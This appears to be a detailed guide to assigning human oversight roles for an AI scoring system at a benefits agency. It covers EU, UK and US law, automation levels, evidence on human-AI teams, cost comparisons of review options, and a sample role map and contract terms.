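According to Legal 500, a system already in use when the high-risk rules begin comes under them only if its design changes significantly after that date. A private employer could therefore keep using an old, unchanged hiring tool indefinitely without coming under the rules. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design never changes. The benefits agency would have until then to bring an unchanged model already in service into compliance, but if it bought a new one in 2028, the duties would apply from the start.

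### EU data protection law and the SCHUFA ruling

The agency can't wait until 2027 to define its reviewers' authority, because EU data protection law already applies. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places its duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. The agency is the controller here, even if the software company processes the data on its behalf.

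Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and contains suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the controller must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A public agency would more likely rely on a law, which would set out the safeguards the agency has to provide.

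Human involvement therefore has a different effect in the two laws. A system on the AI Act's high-risk list stays there however many people review its output. But a decision that a person really makes falls outside Article 22, which gives organisations a reason to present routine approval as human judgement. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, a controller can't avoid Article 22 through token human involvement, and the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

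The Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. After a bank refused a woman's loan application, she asked SCHUFA for information about her score and how it was calculated. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general description of its method but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplied scores and that the banks made the decisions.

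The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The Court reasoned that counting only the bank's refusal would leave a gap in the applicant's protection, because SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing and the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

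A chart that places the decision at the last human signature can therefore be legally wrong. The ruling concerned a credit agency and its clients, but similar reasoning could apply when one organisation produces both the score and the final decision. Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 claims flagged in a normal month are sound, but the benefits agency's reviewers stop 990. They would be following the score even where the documents contradict it, and a claimant could argue that the agency had in effect decided when it calculated the score. Careful reviewers might stop all 700 bad claims and wrongly stop 60 sound ones. Stopping 760 claims would be much better evidence that the reviewers are making the decisions themselves.

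The Court set no percentage at which a score becomes a decision, and the rate at which reviewers agree with the model can mislead on its own. If the model were right about 990 of 1,000 flags, good reviewers would also stop 990 claims. The agency would need to know how many flags were correct before it could conclude anything from the agreement rate.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to list the conditions under which organisations may make solely automated decisions. An organisation that copies the article into its policies should record the version it used.

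### The test in the United Kingdom

The UK has already rewritten its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026.

UK rules allow solely automated decisions more widely than EU rules do. The controller must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits still apply when a decision uses sensitive data, such as health information. A British agency whose model used disability records to assess housing claims would have to meet those limits, even if most claims contained no such records.

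Parliament did not spell out what makes involvement meaningful, but it let ministers specify by regulation what does or doesn't count. The SCHUFA ruling does not bind British courts, though they may take it into account. Under either approach, review by someone who can't change the result is poor evidence that a human made the decision.

### Federal agencies in the United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set requirements for federal agencies in memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025. The memorandum doesn't bind private companies or state governments, so a state benefits agency would have to look to its own state's law.

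OMB's strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. These include decisions about access to government services and housing. As in the Commission's draft, a system can qualify with or without human oversight of the decision.

An agency using high-impact AI has to test it before deployment, assess its likely effects and monitor it afterwards. It must train the people who operate it, provide suitable human oversight and accountability, and give affected people access to human review or appeal where appropriate. OMB gave agencies a year to adopt these practices, and they must stop using a system that doesn't comply unless they have a waiver.

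The memorandum also requires each agency to have a Chief AI Officer, a role that the European laws do not create. The officer can waive one of the practices for a particular system after making a written determination. If the waiver later contributes to harm, there is a record of who granted it. This partly solves the problem of finding an accountable owner, although an officer responsible for AI across a whole department may know little about a single benefits model.

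### California's definition of human involvement

California's privacy regulator has written a more precise test for businesses. Its regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions about matters such as loans, housing, jobs and healthcare. A business that uses its output without human involvement has substantially replaced human decision-making. To count as human involvement, a person must:

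- know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

This is the most useful of the legal definitions for writing a role description, because an organisation can check each part of it. Suppose a private lender in California copied the benefits agency's signature rule. Its reviewer would analyse the file but would need the team leader's signature to approve a loan with a high risk score, and the team leader might sign without reading the file. Each would meet part of the definition, but neither would clearly meet all of it. The lender could fix this by letting the reviewer approve these loans or by having the team leader analyse the files herself.

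Businesses that use technology covered by the regulations have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must notify people before using it, give them access to information about its use and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. One exception applies if a business lets people appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. A business that relies on this exception must create and staff that role.

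A separate California law, from September 2026, deals with firing decisions made by AI alone. Firing is also a significant decision under the privacy regulations, so an employer should check its dismissal procedure against both.

The table groups the main duties by the body that holds them. Most of these laws also interact with rights to an explanation, which affect the information each role needs.

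| Law or policy | Who holds the duty | Main duty | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer | Appoint competent people with authority and support; monitor the system and suspend it if necessary | Same dates; existing systems for public authorities by 2 August 2030 |
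| GDPR, Article 22 | Controller | Make solely automated significant decisions only under an exception, with safeguards | Since 25 May 2018 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Controller | Inform people, hear them, and allow human intervention and challenge | Since 5 February 2026 |
| OMB memorandum M-25-21 | US federal agency | Train operators, provide oversight and monitor high-impact AI | Since April 2026 |
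| California privacy regulations | Covered business | Give notice, access and an opt-out or a qualifying alternative | 1 January 2027 |
| California law on AI-only firing | Employer | Follow the limits on leaving firing decisions to AI alone | Enacted September 2026 |

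## Deciding how much the system decides

The law mostly leaves organisations to decide how to divide work between people and AI systems. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee the benefits agency's model, but doesn't specify whether the model should recommend that a reviewer stop a claim or stop the claim itself. The agency should decide this before it assigns roles, because a reviewer who investigates each claim needs more time and different skills than one who has an hour to veto the system's decision.

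NIST acknowledges in the Playbook that "questions remain about how to configure humans and automation" to manage risk. Engineers who design cockpits and control rooms have worked on the same problem for decades, and one of their models is a good starting point.

### Stages and levels of automation

The US Federal Aviation Administration, in the FAA's *Automation* (2003), defines automation as a device or system independently doing a job that a person used to do. Most decisions involve several such jobs. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide them into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and acting on it. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. In the benefits agency, the stages look like this:

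| Stage | Work on a flagged claim | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Collect the claim form, wage records and any payslips | The system collects the records; the reviewer can ask for payslips |
| Analysing it | Compare declared income with reported wages and score the claim | The system |
| Selecting a decision | Choose whether to pay or stop the claim | The reviewer, within the limits of the signature rule |
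| Acting | Send the payment or the letter stopping it | The system, once the reviewer has decided |

The model rates the degree of automation on a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised in 1978. At the bottom, the person gets no help. Further up, the computer suggests one option. At the next level it carries out that option if the person approves, and at the level after that it does so unless the person vetoes it in time. At the top, the computer acts on its own and ignores the person.

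"Human in the loop" can describe almost any of the levels in between. The agency's system could show a reviewer the mismatch in wages and leave the rest to him. It could recommend stopping the claim and wait for his approval, or stop the claim at midnight unless he objects. All three have a human in the loop, but if the reviewer is off sick, the claim waits in the first two and the claimant loses her money in the third. Asking what happens if the person does nothing is a quick way to find out how much a system decides.

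The phrase also leaves out what happens before the decision. Suppose the agency adds software that reads the payslips and gives the reviewer a one-line summary. He still has full authority over the decision, but he now bases it on what the software selected. If the summary gave only the month's total, it would not show the two payrolls.

The Robodebt redesign automated most of the decisions, but it also made recipients, instead of compliance officers, gather the evidence. That second change did much of the damage, and describing the redesign as a move from manual to automatic, instead of stage by stage, leaves it out.

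Parasuraman and his co-authors suggest choosing a provisional level of automation for each stage, then checking how it would affect the remaining people's mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skill. The payslip software, for example, would lighten the reviewer's workload, but after a year of reading summaries he might be worse at spotting an odd payslip. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is, how much harm a wrong decision or action could do, and how easily the system fits with others.

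Later researchers doubt that the model can predict how people will behave. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports on a paper in which David Kaber of North Carolina State University examined the model's assumptions. In a reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that such models may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that researchers should study real operating environments more. The stages are still useful for describing a design precisely, but an agency has to test its reviewers to know how they will perform at a given level.

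The model also doesn't cover who is accountable for the result. Two agencies could automate all four stages to the same degree even if only one has an accountable owner.

### Choosing a configuration

For decisions about people, how much the system should decide depends mainly on how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone can reverse it, how much time there is to decide, how many cases there are, and whether the human decision-maker has evidence that the system lacks.

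One of the two possible mistakes can be worse than the other. The agency loses some money if it pays an improper claim, but someone may lose their home if it stops a sound one. The agency can therefore let the system pay claims automatically but require a person to decide whether to stop one. Under its Map function, NIST suggests recording who could be harmed and how, and setting a level of risk above which the organisation will not use the system. It also wants the decision to go ahead to be independent of anyone's financial or reputational interest in it, which would rule out leaving the decision to the managers who bought the model.

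Whether a mistake is reversible depends partly on the procedure around the system. The agency can pay a wrongly stopped claim later, but that doesn't undo an eviction. If it gave claimants three weeks to send payslips before stopping any money, many mistakes would do little harm. This works only if claimants read the letter and can get the payslips. In the Robodebt pilots, only about 40% of people made contact.

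The time available limits what a person can contribute. Uber's software identified an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, which was too late for a person to take over. When a system has to act that fast, people can set the conditions in which it may run or check afterwards what it did. A benefits decision can usually wait a few days, so the agency can't justify a weak review by citing a lack of time.

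High volume is the usual argument for automation. At half an hour a claim, the agency would need 5,000 hours a month to read all 10,000 claims. But volume also multiplies a system's mistakes, and an organisation that lacks the resources to review the cases may also lack the resources to correct the mistakes. Before DHS planned to act on 866,857 mismatches, it had reviewed about 20,000 files a year.

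Evidence is probably the most neglected of these considerations. Adding a person provides little independent information if that person relies on the same evidence as the system. A reviewer who sees only the score and the wage record that produced it is likely to repeat the model's mistake, while one who asks for payslips can discover that an employer ran two payrolls in a month. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes the same problem in research, where a scientist and an AI system may agree only because they have drawn on the same papers and data.

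These considerations often conflict. The agency's number of claims favours automation, while the harm from a wrong stop favours careful review. Its existing split between automatic payment and human review is a sensible compromise. If reviewers had too many flagged claims to review properly, the agency could flag fewer or stop using the model. NIST suggests considering non-AI alternatives from the start, including mostly manual methods.

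### When people and AI do better together

Many organisations assume that a person working with an AI system will do better than either alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this with a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies. They registered their plan in advance and searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Of 5,126 papers, 74 met their criteria. These covered 106 experiments that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together, giving 370 comparisons.

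They expressed each comparison as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by their standard deviation, corrected for small samples. Combinations of a person and an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever of the two was better alone. On average, the AI helped the person, but using only the better of the two would have worked better.

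Two tasks from a single study show how this happens. Both used the same design and an equally accurate AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 69%, so working together helped the people but made the result worse than the AI's alone. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 90%, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

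The wider data fit that explanation. The combination beat both people and AI alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were the better of the two, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was better. Results also varied by type of task. In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, combinations did 0.27 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. In creation tasks, such as writing text or making images, they did 0.19 better. That gain rested on only 34 comparisons and could have been chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

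Stopping a benefit claim is a decision task, and in over 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as the agency's reviewers do. The average result is therefore a reason to doubt that adding reviewers will improve on the model, but a weaker one if the reviewers can gather their own evidence. Participants in the hotel task couldn't do so, for example by calling the hotel. They had only the review and the AI's prediction, sometimes with information about the AI's accuracy.

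The averages also cover very different experiments, and most of the variation between results was real rather than sampling error. Comparing the combination with the better of two measured averages makes it look slightly worse than it is, because the higher average tends to be partly luck. More important for the agency, many of the experiments measured only overall accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that people may still be worth including if they prevent rare but very serious errors, and suggest measures that account for how serious each kind of error is.

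### Newer evidence

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, such as classifiers, and there were already signs that the result might not last. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction among its studies from 2022 and 2023.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI, using a system in which AI agents find the studies, extract the numbers and update the results as new papers appear. The run of 26 October 2026 covered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. Combinations of people and AI again beat people working alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 comparisons, from 54 experiments, also included results for the AI alone. In these, the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35 standard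 deviations, or by 0.20 after the researchers removed outliers.

So better AI hasn't removed the problem, at least in the studies published so far. The update includes only peer-reviewed papers, so many of its experiments probably used models much less capable than current ones. The AI agents may also have made mistakes. The researchers themselves checked 30 papers at each step, which they call a sanity check rather than a formal reliability study. In a separate check, an AI auditor from a different developer agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers.

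The update gives more support to dividing the work. Relative to people alone and to the better of the person or the AI alone, combinations did better when the two handled different parts of a task. In 2024 only three experiments had tried a fixed division of this kind, too few to draw a conclusion. The newer finding is still a correlation, and experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The researchers also did not correct for the number of factors they tested. But the finding fits the four-stage model, in which a designer gives each stage to whichever does it better. In the agency, the AI could search 10,000 claims for mismatches while reviewers find out why each one occurred.

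The evidence on explanations is less settled. In 2024, showing people an explanation of the AI's output made no significant difference. In the 2026 data, people's gains over working alone were larger when the AI gave explanations.

Some of the poor results may come from how researchers run experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses the 74 papers from the first meta-analysis and finds that most of them overlooked features that help people learn, such as telling participants whether their decisions were right. Studies that gave this feedback had somewhat better results, though the evidence is tentative. The agency's reviewers may also lack this feedback, because a reviewer who stops a claim may never hear that the payslips later showed he was wrong.

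### What each option costs the agency

The agency can compare configurations using its own figures, since averages across experiments don't show which one it should choose. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, set out a way to decide whether a person or a machine should detect a fault. The method is to choose the option with the highest expected value, calculated from how often each misses real faults and raises false alarms, how common faults are, and what right and wrong decisions are worth.

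Suppose the software company offers the agency a new version of its model after improper claims have become less common. Of 10,000 claims a month, 500 are now improper, meaning that the agency should not pay them. The new version flags 800 claims, of which 400 are improper and 400 are sound, and misses the other 100 improper claims.

The agency estimates that wrongly stopping a sound claim costs $2,000, including the harm to the claimant, and that paying an improper one costs $1,000. It has four options to compare:

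- With **no system**, it pays every claim. The 500 improper ones cost 500 × $1,000 = $500,000.
- With **automatic stopping**, it stops all 800 flagged claims. The 400 sound ones cost 400 × $2,000 = $800,000 and the 100 missed ones cost $100,000, for a total of $900,000.
- With **careful review**, reviewers spend half an hour on each flag, or 400 hours at $60 an hour, which costs $24,000. They release (that is, pay) 70% of the sound claims, so they wrongly stop 120, at a cost of $240,000. They also release 10% of the improper ones, and these 40 cost $40,000. With $100,000 for the missed claims, the total is $404,000.
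- With **weak review**, reviewers spend the same time but release only 20% of the sound claims and 5% of the improper ones. They wrongly stop 320 claims, at a cost of $640,000, and release 20 improper ones, at a cost of $20,000. Adding the $24,000 for review and the $100,000 for missed claims gives $784,000.

| Option | Sound claims stopped | Improper claims paid | Total mistakes | Monthly cost |
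|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system | 0 | 500 | 500 | $500,000 |
| Automatic stopping | 400 | 100 | 500 | $900,000 |
| Careful review | 120 | 140 | 260 | $404,000 |
| Weak review | 320 | 120 | 440 | $784,000 |

Automatic stopping and having no system lead to the same number of mistakes, so both are 95% accurate, but automatic stopping costs $400,000 more. Weak review is more accurate than having no system but costs $284,000 more, so an agency that looked only at accuracy would choose it over paying everyone.

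The agency's choice of comparison also matters. Weak review saves $116,000 compared with automatic stopping, so a report on only what reviewers add to the model would show a success. The agency would discover the loss only if it also compared weak review with not using the model.

It can also work out how good its reviewers need to be. Suppose they still release 10% of the improper claims they see. Review, missed claims and released improper claims then cost $24,000 + $100,000 + $40,000 = $164,000, however many sound claims the reviewers release. Having no system costs $500,000, which leaves at most $336,000 for wrongly stopped claims, or 168 claims at $2,000 each. To break even, the reviewers therefore have to release at least 232 of the 400 sound claims, or 58%.

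### Which assumptions matter

The total cost depends heavily on the release rate for sound claims, since each percentage point is four claims, or $8,000 a month. If reviewers approved every flag, the total would be $924,000, more than with automatic stopping, because the agency would also be paying reviewers who changed no outcomes. A job description doesn't show the release rate, so the agency has to measure it before relying on the calculation.

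The cost of the reviewers' time has little effect. Doubling review time to an hour a claim would add $24,000, which the agency would recover if the release rate for sound claims rose by three percentage points. Careful review could take up to two and a half hours per flag before the agency did worse than with no system. An agency that rushes its reviewers to save money is probably cutting the wrong expense. These totals leave out the price of the model, and careful review would lose its advantage over having no system if the model cost more than $96,000 a month.

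The result can reverse if improper claims become less common. Suppose they fell to 250 a month and the model kept the same error rates, catching 80% of improper claims and flagging about 4.2% of sound ones. Having no system would then cost $250,000, while careful review would cost about $335,000, because there would be fewer improper claims to catch and slightly more sound ones to flag by mistake. The same model and equally good reviewers would then do more harm than good. This is a good reason to follow NIST's suggestion to evaluate the costs of failure regularly and use them to decide whether to keep a system running.

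The $2,000 cost of a wrongly stopped claim is the hardest figure to defend because it puts a price on missed rent and distress. If it were $3,000, careful reviewers would have to release 72% of sound claims to break even, so 70% would no longer be enough. If the agency gave claimants time to send payslips and this cut the cost to $500, even weak review would bring the total down to $304,000. Making mistakes easier to reverse could therefore save more than improving the reviewers.

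The agency might also count only its own costs. Claimants bear most of the harm from a wrongly stopped claim, and the agency might spend just $200 handling the complaint. Automatic stopping would then cost $180,000 and careful review $188,000, so a director who looked only at the agency's budget would remove the reviewers. Whoever sets the cost of a wrongly stopped claim can largely determine the configuration, so the accountable owner should approve that figure and record the reasons.

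## Writing down who does what

Once the benefits agency has decided that people will check every flagged claim, it has to decide who will do the checking and what each person may do. It can record this in a role map. Unlike a job description, which lists one person's duties, a role map starts from the decisions, so it also shows any that are assigned to nobody.

The agency can draw one up in four steps:

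1. List every decision about the system, from purchase to retirement. Before the model runs, someone decides whether to buy it, on what terms, and whether its test results are good enough. While it runs, someone pays or stops each flagged claim, hears appeals, accepts or refuses updates, and suspends the scores if they go wrong. Eventually someone decides when to stop using it and which records to keep.
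2. Name one person who answers for each decision. The director, as accountable owner, also answers for any decision that the agency forgot to list.
3. For each role, state the task, the authority to carry it out, the information it needs, the deadline, a deputy and the escalation route, which is where a case or concern goes next.
4. Have each person read their entry and confirm it. A reviewer may reply that he can't do what the map says because his software won't let him release a payment, and the agency should find this out before it starts.

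A system's retirement is easy to leave out because it may be years away. In the Playbook, NIST suggests that policies for decommissioning a system cover data retention, other systems that depend on it and possible future investigations. If a claimant appeals in March against a score from a model the agency switched off in January, someone has to be able to find that score.

### GOVERN 2.1 to 2.3

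Under GOVERN 2.1, NIST lists twelve positions and functions whose responsibilities an organisation's policies should define. They are boards or advisory committees, senior management, AI audit, product management, project management, design, development, human-AI interaction, testing and evaluation, procurement, impact assessment, and oversight. The list suits a company that builds AI better than an agency that buys it. Reviewers presumably come under human-AI interaction, and no function on the list covers appeals, although NIST asks elsewhere for ways to contest a system's output. An agency can still use the list to look for gaps by writing "software company" or "not needed" beside the functions it doesn't have.

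NIST also suggests that development and testing have separate management. If a developer and a tester reported to the same manager, that manager could press the tester to finish early to meet a launch date. The agency employs no developers, but it has a similar problem if it relies on the software company's own test results. It needs to choose its own tester, who tries the model on the agency's past claims before the director approves the model.

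GOVERN 2.2 is mainly about training, but it also covers the last two steps of the procedure. NIST suggests that staff acknowledge and commit to their roles, and that organisations define internal and external routes for raising concerns. The external route matters when the person at the top of the internal one is the problem. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends protecting whistleblowers who reasonably believe their organisation is breaking the law or endangering the public. Some of the public servants who felt silenced over Robodebt might have used such a route.

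NIST's suggested actions for executive responsibility (GOVERN 2.3) include declaring how much risk the organisation will accept and giving each level of management the power and resources to manage it. An executive who accepts responsibility but doesn't fund an overseer has done only part of this. NIST also suggests documenting whether the person ultimately responsible for the system's decisions knows its intended uses and limitations, which a director can't learn from a monthly count of stopped claims alone.

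### Responsibility charts

Many organisations record roles in a RACI chart, named after the words responsible, accountable, consulted and informed. UConn's *The Benefits of RACI Charting* describes it as a grid with activities or decisions along one side and people or roles along the other. Each cell shows which of the four parts, if any, a person plays. NHS Education for Scotland's *RACI matrix* adds that every task should have at least one responsible role and one accountable role.

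For the decision to pay or stop a flagged claim, the agency might mark the reviewer as responsible, the team leader as accountable and the overseer as informed. This passes the check, but the chart would look the same whether or not the reviewer needed a signature to pay a claim that scores above 80. UConn lists having "the responsibility, but not the authority" among the complaints that suggest a chart is needed, yet none of the four labels gives anyone authority. McKinsey's *The limits of RACI* objects that people marked as responsible or accountable may not know whether they get to decide, and that too many others end up with a vote or a veto.

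The chart also omits deadlines, as The Digital Project Manager points out, and the hours each task takes. Suppose the reviewers stop 720 of the 1,000 flagged claims in a month and a quarter of those claimants appeal. At two hours each, the 180 appeals take 360 hours, and a full-time employee works about 150 hours a month. The agency would need three appeals officers, but a chart that marked only one as responsible would still look complete.

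A RACI chart is quick to make and shows when a task has no owner or two owners, so it is a reasonable first draft of a role map. But it doesn't record competence, so someone who has never read a payslip gets the same "R" as an expert.

### Three lines, or fewer

A role map should also stop people from being the only check on their own work. The Institute of Internal Auditors' (IIA) three-lines model sorts an organisation's roles with this in mind. According to its *Statements of Position* (2026), the IIA published a new version on 8 July 2026 and withdrew its earlier position paper. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) summarises the current lines. Managers and operational staff form the first line and deal with risk in their daily work. Specialists in the second line advise, monitor and challenge them. Internal auditors form the third line, take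 no management decisions and report to the board.

In the agency, the reviewers, the team leader and the director belong to the first line, and the overseer and the independent tester belong to the second. An internal auditor would check whether the overseer investigates when the number of mistaken flags rises. Mims notes that the second line needs enough separation from the first to identify patterns. For the same reason, the agency needs someone to look at all ten reviewers' figures together.

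The appeals officer is harder to place because she decides individual claims, as the first line does, but has to be independent of the people in it. The IIA wrote the model mainly for boards, which want reliable information about risk, whereas an appeal exists for the claimant. An agency that copied the three lines into its chart could easily leave appeals out.

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) proposes the model for companies that develop AI. It argues that the model could help them find and close gaps in how they cover risks, and help boards oversee managers. This argument supports trying the model but is not evidence that it reduces harm.

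A small organisation may not have enough people for three lines, as NIST acknowledges. The IIA allows some merging, but says a head of internal audit who takes on second-line duties needs safeguards to protect the auditors' independence. The IIA's newsletter for boards, *Tone at the Top* (2026), quotes the new statement as saying that the design should reflect the organisation's context and risk profile. While the IIA was drafting the update, the Society for Corporate Governance (2026) asked it to repeat that the model is a conceptual framework and not a standard or benchmark. Even the 2020 version did not call for a separate department. Radical Compliance's *IIA Unveils New Three Lines Model* explains that the 2020 version defined the second line by the support it gives managers, which suits organisations without dedicated risk teams.

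NIST's alternative is "effective challenge", in which experts question important decisions and have the authority and stature to change them. A town council with six staff might use the same model on 300 claims a month. One officer could review the flagged claims, and a colleague from another service could check a sample of them and have the power to suspend the scores. The council could also hire an outside tester once a year and exchange appeals with a neighbouring council. NIST also suggests that organisations without a full governance programme can use an incident response plan to deal with failures. For the council, this might be a single page listing who switches off the scores and who phones the software company.

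### The bank guidance behind the Playbook

Effective challenge is an established idea in bank supervision. NIST cites the Federal Reserve's 2011 letter on model risk (SR 11-7) and a 2021 OCC handbook for several of its suggestions on roles. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other bank regulators on 17 April, replaces the letter. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the handbook among the documents that the regulators rescinded.

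The new guidance keeps the main points about roles. It recommends clear responsibilities and attention to conflicts of interest, for instance when the people who build models and those who validate them have different incentives. Effective challenge requires expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough influence to bring about change. Internal auditors should judge whether others manage model risk well, without repeating their work. The regulators also say that the quality of validation depends on its rigour, not on the organisation's structure. That should reassure the council with six staff, but it would not justify a large agency letting a software company validate its own work.

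Banks don't have to follow the guidance. The regulators say they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they may act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It doesn't cover generative or agentic AI.

A public body that borrows the guidance's roles also needs wider definitions of a model and of model risk. The guidance leaves out fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, so Robodebt's averaging formula would probably not have counted as a model. It defines model risk by financial consequences, which for the agency would include improper payments but not a claimant's eviction.

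### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for the policies and processes an organisation uses to manage AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces the 2023 text as an Indian standard. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *Information technology*, lists a 2026 European edition.

Clause 5.3 requires top management to assign and communicate responsibilities and authorities for the relevant roles. It specifies only two jobs, neither of which requires seeing a claim: making sure that the management system conforms to the standard, and reporting to top management on how the system performs.

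The annexes go further, with a control that calls for the organisation to define and allocate AI roles according to its needs. The accompanying guidance suggests areas such as human oversight, data quality and supplier relationships. An organisation can leave a control out if it justifies the omission in writing. Only the guidance mentions giving human reviewers the authority to override the system, as one example of what oversight can include. So the agency could probably keep its signature rule and still conform to the standard.

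The standard is more detailed than the Playbook on how staff report concerns. Its guidance recommends confidential or anonymous reporting, qualified staff with the power to investigate and resolve concerns, and protection from reprisals for anyone who reports or investigates one. The standard also requires documented evidence that people are competent, and impartial auditors. NIST is clearer about separating overseers from users, so an organisation could take its list of roles from NIST and its record-keeping from ISO.

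### What the contract has to settle

The agency can assign work to its own staff, but it can bind the software company only by contract. The *AI Roles & Interdependency Framework*, published by the App Association, a trade association for small technology businesses, shows why a general division of labour isn't enough. Under the framework, developers should specify appropriate uses and design interfaces that let people act safely on the output. Deploying organisations should follow the developer's instructions and keep the flexibility to override automated decisions. But the framework lists explanations, feedback mechanisms and human oversight options as examples for both groups, so each could assume that the other will supply them.

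The contract should first set out the limits of use. Under the guidance in ISO/IEC 42001, a supplier should tell its customer the limits of the domain in which a system is valid. If the company trained the benefits model on employees but not on self-employed people, the contract should state this and say who keeps self-employed claimants out, because a warning in a manual won't stop the software from scoring them. The contract should also rule out untested uses, such as choosing which claimants to prosecute.

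The agency could require the supplier to give 30 days' notice of an update, describe the change and provide a copy to test. The contract has to define an update broadly enough to include retraining, a new data source or a different cut-off. Urgent security repairs may need a shorter notice period, but not an exemption from notice. The agency also needs the right to go back to the previous version for, say, 90 days. The Federal Reserve notes that suppliers may keep their code and data secret, but still advises banks to have their own staff or outsiders validate supplied models. The agency can't do this without access for testing.

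The company should log each score with the claim number, the time, the model version and the data used, and hand over the records within two working days of a request. If claimants have a year to appeal, the agency needs these records for longer than the AI Act's six-month minimum. It also needs a copy when the contract ends, or it may lose the evidence.

The agency and the company have to notify each other of incidents. ISO/IEC 42001 suggests that organisations find out which types of incident they must report, how quickly, to which authorities and in what detail. The agency could ask the company to report within 24 hours any fault that may have changed scores, including one that the company discovers through another customer. In return, the agency would report suspicious patterns in its own claims.

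The contract should also say what happens when the two sides disagree about the cause of a fault, as they did after the payroll change. They might have ten working days to investigate together, during which the agency can still suspend the scores. If the agency owes a minimum monthly fee for scored claims, suspending the scores will cost it money when it most needs to suspend them.

### The agency's role map

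In this table, whoever holds a role is responsible for the decisions in that role's row. The agency would adjust the deadlines to suit its staff and the laws that apply to it.

| Role | Task | Authority | Information | Deadline | Deputy | Escalation route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Decide each flagged claim and record the reason | Pay or stop any claim alone, whatever its score; ask for payslips | Claim file, wage records, score | 5 working days after the evidence arrives | Another reviewer | Team leader for hard cases; overseer for suspected faults in the model |
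| Team leader | Share out claims; advise on hard cases | Move claims between reviewers; decide a claim that a reviewer passes up | Caseloads, waiting times, files passed up | 1 working day | Team leader from another benefit | Accountable owner |
| Overseer | Track mistakes; sample finished claims, including automatic payments; identify claims that a fault affected; keep the logs | Suspend the scores at once, unless the accountable owner refuses in writing | Pooled decisions and reasons, appeal results, logs | Check the version daily and the figures weekly | Analyst in the finance department | Accountable owner, then chief executive |
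| Model developer (software company) | Maintain and correct the model; report changes and faults | Release an update only after the agency accepts it | Fault reports and the data that the contract allows | 30 days' notice of updates; 24 hours for incidents | Second named contact | The company's contract manager, then the accountable owner |
| Independent tester | Test the model before first use and before each update | Refuse to certify a version; publish the result inside the agency | Test copy, past claims with known answers | 20 working days | Outside testing firm | Accountable owner, then chief executive |
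| Accountable owner (director) | Decide on purchase, contract, first use, updates and retirement; set the cost of each kind of mistake | Approve or withdraw the model; pay for enough staff | Full reports from the overseer and the tester | 2 working days to answer a suspension | Deputy director | Chief executive |
| Appeals officer (three posts) | Decide each appeal afresh | Reverse any decision and order payment | Whole file, new evidence, score and model version | 10 working days | Another appeals officer | Chief executive; repeated mistakes also go to the overseer |

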